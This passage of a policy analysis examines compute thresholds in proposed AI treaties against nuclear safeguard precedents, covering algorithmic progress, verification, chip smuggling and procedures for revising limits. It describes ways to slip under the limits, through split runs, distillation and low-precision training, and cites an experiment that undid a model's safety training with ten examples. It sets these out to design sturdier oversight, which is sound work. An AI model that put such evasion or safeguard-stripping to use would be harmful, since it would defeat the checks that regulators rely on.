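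The last row shows a weakness in the definitions. The draft measures a cluster by the weighted score used in American chip controls, so a chip that runs four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets no higher score for the extra speed. For a training run, however, the draft counts every operation in full, even when the numbers are shorter. This stops developers from hiding compute by using shorter numbers, but it also lets a cluster of the permitted size reach the limit sooner as training in shorter numbers becomes practical.

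The post-training limit is a more immediate problem. On the draft's own assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break the 10²³ limit in 73 days. The two-year figure therefore gives no protection against a group that downloads a powerful model its developer published before the agreement and illegally modifies it in less than three months.

### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed limit

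If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

equivalent compute at today's methods = actual compute × *g*ᵗ

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run in two years will match a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run today, which is more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected an agreement to take one to two years to come into force, so the largest legal run could produce a more capable model than R1 as soon as the agreement took effect. To hold the limit at its original level of capability, governments would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years.

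The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or annual gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that newer data suggested a much faster trend but did not give a number, so the last row of the table is only an illustration.

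| Gain per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Years until a run of 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 2 |

The last column matters because nobody would have to report a run below 10²² FLOP. At a threefold gain, after about four years a developer could legally and secretly train a model that matches the largest models allowed at the start.

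*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 appeared only in large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern holds, the compute limit for unreported runs would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. But small models can also improve by learning from the output of larger ones, which takes little compute.

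Because the thresholds might not be lowered fast enough, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI training much more efficient. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry partly because progress comes in jumps that a yearly review could miss. The transformer design behind current language models, for example, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of average progress.

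The calculation therefore depends on the research ban as much as on the threshold. If the ban works, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce roughly the same capabilities for years. Otherwise, governments will have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to a level where inspectors can no longer find the hardware.

### Other treaty drafts

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap. The treaty would regulate AI systems trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. A conference in Geneva would review the ban at least once a year, and an international agency would later take over adjusting both thresholds.

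Scher and colleagues chose the same figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, for their ban two years later. With training efficiency tripling each year, a run of that size in 2025 could do what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, so the later ban was looser in practice. The 2023 text also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this would have excluded most AI training, which uses numbers with fewer bits. The later draft fixed this by counting operations in whichever way gives the higher total.

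Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed this treaty and several other proposals. Their starting points for regulation differ by a factor of 10,000:

| Proposal | Regulation begins at (FLOP) | Higher limits |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Ban above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory above 10²³; ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
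| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | None listed |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | None listed |

Scholefield and colleagues then proposed their own "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A large training run would therefore remain legal unless the auditors objected, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban it unless the technical body made an exception.

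The conditional approach blocks less of the useful research, and a mistake in the compute figure does less harm because auditors make the final decision. But it depends on auditors being able to recognise a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Auditors might also find the danger only after the developer has finished training.

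### Objections to FLOP as a measure

Critics such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker argue that compute is too unreliable a guide to risk. Scaling laws describe patterns in past results, which may not continue to hold. Erben and colleagues found that compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks much better than its performance on any one of them. A compute threshold therefore can't single out models that are good at, say, designing pathogens, and a small specialised model could be more dangerous than a large general one.

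Supporters mostly accept this and reply that the alternatives are worse. Scholefield and colleagues report that there is no standard measure of data quality and that a model's design is hard to express as a number. Parameters are easy to count but harder for outsiders to monitor than compute. Developers can test capabilities only once a model exists. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should act as a filter that leads to closer examination, and that there should be a procedure for updating it.

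That reply works well for the European and Californian laws. If the threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and in Europe the Commission can add a dangerous model that the threshold misses. The reply is less convincing for a ban, because a wrong threshold could stop a valuable project or permit a catastrophic one. Scher and colleagues partly address the first error with exemptions and guard against the second mainly by setting the limit low.

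Another objection is that developers no longer get most of their improvements from one large initial training run. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning. Models can also give better answers by using more compute each time they run, which a limit on training doesn't count. The 10²³ limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers some post-training, but the draft's definitions include no clear rule for adding up repeated runs on the same model. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so it is harder to avoid by dividing the work into separate runs.

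A compute threshold would be hardest to apply if dangerous systems took so little compute to train that nobody could enforce the limit. A single H100 at full 16-bit speed performs 10²⁰ operations in about 28 hours. If that were enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to watch individual chips in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues warn that unchecked algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of their case for restricting research as well as compute.

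## Which parts of the nuclear models carry over to a compute trigger

Limits on computing borrow several ideas from nuclear practice, some of which have worked much better than others. The table compares the nuclear cases with computing limits that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed.

| Case | What it measures | Who decides | Legal force | How often revised | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
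| Trigger lists | Purpose of the design | Supplier governments, by consensus | Through national law | About every four years (Zangger list) | Missed goods with ordinary uses |
| Dual-use list | Physical performance | Supplier governments, by consensus | Through national law | Most years | Covers ordinary trade; buyers can stay just outside it |
| Catch-all | Known or suspected end use | Exporters and licensing officials | Through national law | Seldom needs it | Depends on a tip |
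| Significant quantity | Mass of material | IAEA, advised by experts | None | Not since 1980 | Smaller than the measurement error at large plants |
| 20 percent line | Share of uranium-235 | American regulators, then the IAEA | National security rules | Not since 1980 | Reactor designers settled just below it |
| Effective kilogram | Mass weighted by enrichment | States, in the model agreement | Binding | Not since 1965 | Poor guide to whether a loss matters |
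| US computer limits | Theoretical speed | President, with notice to Congress | Binding | Five increases from 1999 to 2002 | Buyers linked smaller machines |
| US chip limits | Speed and density | Commerce Department | Binding | Rewritten after a year | Nvidia designed chips to fit below them |
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | European Commission | Binding | Not yet | No decision on an ageing figure |
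| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Operations used in training | Technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes | Would bind its parties | At any time | Untried |

The case for a nuclear-style compute trigger depends on five premises: inspectors can count compute as they count nuclear material, more compute means more danger, the dangerous amount stays stable, compute has few substitutes, and an agency can update the threshold.

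### Counting compute like material

Accounting has the most support of any part of the comparison. Baker lists it among the similarities, with AI chips in place of uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says compute is detectable and quantifiable because large-scale development needs so much physical hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system, including its material accountancy, "a vital role model".

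Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that software is intangible. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield replies that this is true of a trained model but not of training one, which takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Belfield compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges.

Enrichment is a better comparison for compute than plutonium. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium measurement can weigh the material again later, but they can't remeasure an arithmetic operation after it has run. They can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor, but they need reliable logs or meters to learn what the chips did. But enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Experts disagree about whether verification hardware could fill this gap when the states involved are rivals.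 The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Another difference is that a trained model is ready to run, whereas low-enriched uranium needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors therefore have to act before a dangerous training run finishes, which makes advance notice more important than accurate records.

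Two other criticisms weaken the case for a compute trigger less than they seem to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Its example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that inspectors who are less capable than those they inspect can still verify something physical, but not a capability.

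Both objections apply to testing what a model can do. Counting chips and reading power meters are physical measurements, so the objections favour a compute trigger over one based on capability tests.

### Whether more compute means more danger

If ten laboratories each have 8 kilograms of plutonium, together they hold ten significant quantities (SQs), and a government could combine the material. Training compute does not add up in this way, because ten separate runs of 10²³ FLOP produce ten modest models rather than one model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The IAEA can usefully express a country's nuclear material as a total in SQs, but a country's total FLOP would be a poor guide to its most dangerous model. A compute trigger therefore has to apply to all the compute that goes into a single model.

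Compute also has no known equivalent of a critical mass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives no exact figure for "large-scale" compute because that might suggest "a specific quantity is known to be especially significant". It says that small differences in compute usually lead to small differences in performance. Any compute limit therefore marks a point in a gradual increase, as the 20 percent enrichment line does.

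A more serious objection is that some very small runs can make a model much more dangerous. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Gomes, describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on a closed commercial model as well as an open one. If the model has 7 billion parameters and is trained on ten 500-token examples five times over, the training takes about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the amount at which Scher and colleagues would require a report.

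Defenders can answer that the original training run created the ability and the ten examples only exposed it. That is a good answer, but it means governments would have to set the limit according to what a model of a given size can do without its safeguards, since anyone with the weights can remove them.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference (running a finished model), although extra compute at that stage can also make the model more capable. A limit on hardware speed would cover both training and inference. Two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a strict limit of this kind, set at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters that inspectors would already be watching, but this is uncertain.

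### Whether the dangerous amount is stable

Knowledge of weapon design has spread since the United Nations published its estimate of 8 kilograms of plutonium in 1967. If Cochran and Paine were right to propose 1 kilogram in 1994, and the whole difference came from knowledge spreading, the plutonium needed for a weapon would have fallen by about 7 percent a year. The US Energy Department's declassified figure of 4 kilograms would imply a fall of under 3 percent a year. Both calculations exaggerate the trend, because American designers already knew the relevant techniques in the 1950s.

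If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls eightfold in less than two years. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the upper end an eightfold fall takes six months. A compute threshold could therefore be off by as much as the IAEA's harshest critics say its plutonium figure is within two years at most. The minimum compute for a given capability is also unknown, whereas physics sets a minimum for plutonium.

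The IAEA could leave its significant quantity (SQ) figure unchanged for half a century partly because the error could not grow very large. States' legal duties also do not depend on the SQ, so an outdated value mainly makes inspections less thorough. With a threefold gain each year, a compute limit left unchanged for five years would be wrong by a factor of 243. If the limit were a ban, the error would change what was legal.

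Every year, a compute agency would have to overcome the kind of resistance from governments and industry that has kept the SQ unchanged. Nuclear controls also offer few precedents for large cuts. The NSG, for example, lowered its limit for copper vapour lasers by a quarter over three decades. The American chip rule of October 2023 is a closer precedent, because it brought some densely packed chips under control at a third of the old score. The Bureau of Industry and Security could do this quickly because it didn't need any other government's consent.

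Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of advanced systems. A rising threshold suits a reporting rule but not a ban, because it would let developers legally build increasingly dangerous systems through both larger training runs and better methods.

Scher and colleagues try to keep the dangerous amount of compute stable by restricting research. Governments have similarly kept weapon designs secret, which slowed their spread without stopping it. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the field. But interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so late restrictions would not remove the methods people already knew.

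### Whether substitutes are few

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have almost no substitutes in a nuclear weapon, but an AI developer without enough training compute can use better data, better methods or someone else's model instead. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute when the model runs.

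AI chips are easier to control than nuclear items. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Chips also become outdated within years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile of them as it could with plutonium.

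But a treaty with a low limit would have to account for small numbers of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a smuggling network that handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had shut the network down. At the price of about $31,000 a chip implied by Scher and colleagues, $160 million would buy roughly 5,100 H100s, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days at half their full 16-bit speed. Gaming chips are another source of compute, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end ones with 33 H100s.

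Concentrated production therefore helps governments control very large runs much more than small ones. Belfield accepts that the proposals for an agency and a chip treaty would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train models across scattered sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares published models to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain through export controls in the 1990s. Gomes still wants an agency inspired by the IAEA, but calls the analogy "functional and institutional, not literal".

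### Five test cases

The nuclear agreements contain five features that a compute treaty could adapt: illustrative lists, parameters, catch-alls, weighted units such as the effective kilogram, and detection goals. The tests below use the thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires reports above 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

| Test case | Device that catches it | Main cost |
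|---|---|---|
| Run just under the limit | Detection goal, used to set a safety margin | Developers lose part of their allowance |
| Run split between two developers | Illustrative definition of a single run | A record of every model's ancestry |
| Heavy post-training of an old model | Weighted unit | Stops some harmless adaptation |
| Small model trained on a large one's outputs | Weighted unit, but only partly | Detailed records from both developers |
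| Run in low-precision arithmetic | Weighted unit | Penalises efficient number formats |

A parameter alone would not reliably catch any of these runs.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer plans a run of 9.9 × 10²³. The run is legal, even though the model would be almost the same at the limit. A catch-all that punished developers for staying below the limit would make the limit useless as guidance. Measurement error is the main difficulty. If the inspectors' meters have a standard error of 5 percent, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has a 1 in 20 chance of measuring below 9.2 × 10²³. Inspectors who accept that risk should approve only runs that measure below that figure. Developers would then lose 8 percent of their allowance or have to pay for better meters.

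If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and gives it to another for the same amount of further training, the draft would stop the second company, because its work counts as post-training. But ten companies in a row could each add slightly less than 10²³ FLOP, because the draft has no clear rule for adding up their work.

A treaty could instead define a run as all training that contributes to one model, and list examples such as successive training, merging models and exchanging updates between sites. The effective-kilogram rules similarly add up successive shipments to one country, and the American rule of November 2026 treats linked data centres as one. Under this definition, every model would need a record of the models it was built from and the compute used to train them. That would be a huge task, because the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models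 by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

The definition would not help inspectors find two companies that secretly exchanged updates over the internet. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but expects that competent adversaries might evade detection. Limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters could also help, and the draft by Scher and colleagues already sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

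**Heavy post-training of an old model.** Only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* gives a figure for post-training. Scher and colleagues' draft sets that limit at a tenth of the limit for new models, which in effect counts each operation on an old model as ten. A weighted unit could make this explicit and allow a running total for each model. Ten post-training runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP on one model would then count as 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit for new models, although the draft allows each run on its own.

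This would also stop some useful work, such as teaching an old model a new language. It would not catch the ten-example attack, which uses almost no compute. Governments would need a catch-all for that, and the draft's first article has a broad one, which forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. As with the Malaysian centrifuge parts, officials would probably need a tip before they could use it.

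**A small model trained on a large one's outputs.** Distillation is attractive for small models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) typically performs worse than distillation at that size and costs substantially more. Suppose a model with 14 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens written by DeepSeek-V3. The total depends on what the treaty counts:

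- the small model's training: 6 × 14 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which nobody would have to report
- that training plus the writing of the text: about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which a developer would have to report
- both of these plus DeepSeek-V3's own training: about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty would ban

Counting all of the large model's training compute would ban every model distilled from DeepSeek-V3, however small or harmless. Counting the compute used to generate the training text is more reasonable, but a developer could still stay below 10²² by using less text. The draft's list of approved techniques would not help, because it applies only above 10²².

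Checking the declaration would also take a lot of paperwork. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) says that verifying a student model requires documents on the source of the teacher's training data and exactly how the distillation worked. The two models may belong to rival companies, and ordinary internet text already includes some written by AI systems.

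**A run in low-precision arithmetic.** A developer performs 2 × 10²⁴ operations with 4-bit numbers. Weighted by bit length, as in the American chip score, these count as 5 × 10²³ operations with 16-bit numbers, which is half the limit. The draft uses the higher of the weighted and unweighted counts, so it would ban the run. This is the easiest of the five cases because inspectors need to know only the number format and the number of operations. The rule may be too strict, since it gives a developer using 4-bit numbers only a quarter of the allowance, measured in 16-bit terms, and a short operation may contribute less to training than a long one.

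### How to revise the figure

Building an agency that could update a compute limit takes a long time. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that AI is developing so quickly that progress needs to be faster than it was for nuclear institutions.

Once the agency exists, the choice of procedure depends largely on what happens if governments fail to agree, because an unchanged compute limit loosens in practice every month.

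Consensus is therefore a poor choice, though it is the usual one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how Russia used its position in the Wassenaar Arrangement to impede updates to export control lists. Other members had to adopt controls outside the group, and they could not expel Russia because that would also have required consensus. A smaller group does not solve the problem. Under New START, the 2011 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, a joint commission handled disputes, but by January 2023 Russia had not attended a meeting since October 2021. The draft by Scher and colleagues depends on the same kind of cooperation between the United States and China.

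**A two-thirds vote** removes any single country's veto. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) generally needs 28 votes for a decision. The IAEA's history also supports voting. Baker found that changes the agency could adopt by majority, such as new inspection technology, came years sooner and were applied in more countries than those that national legislatures had to ratify. But it would be hard to get the leading AI powers to join. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Neither country is likely to let countries with few chips set a limit on its companies.

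**An expert body** can act quickly. The IAEA's advisers recommended values for the significant quantity within two years of their first meeting, and the agency adopted them without amending a treaty. But experts need information that governments and companies may withhold. The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly solves this by having a technical body monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would show how much developers could achieve with a given amount of compute. The body would also need good staff, and Wasil and colleagues doubt that an agency with only a policing role would attract them.

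**An automatic schedule** would lower the limit each year unless governments intervened. Developers could plan for it, and a deadlock would no longer loosen the limit. Choosing the rate is the hard part. If it followed the two- to sixfold yearly gain cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall after three years to 1.25 × 10²³ at the lower rate and 4.6 × 10²¹ at the higher one, a 27-fold difference.

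More data may not settle the question soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that used similar amounts of training compute and found gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If progress comes in jumps like these, a smooth schedule will be too strict in most years and far too loose after a breakthrough.

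Combining procedures would work better than using any one alone. The treaty could halve the limit every year, a rate at the cautious end of the estimates and so less likely to ban harmless work. The expert body could order an immediate, deeper cut if monitored runs showed faster progress. Governments could stop either cut only with a three-quarters vote. The OPCW has a similar rule for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

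The leading powers might reject this arrangement too, although they would at least know the normal rate of reduction before they signed. The yearly halving also could not continue indefinitely. It would bring the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in a little over three years. On the draft's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that amount in 73 days, so governments would by then have to register smaller clusters as well. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.
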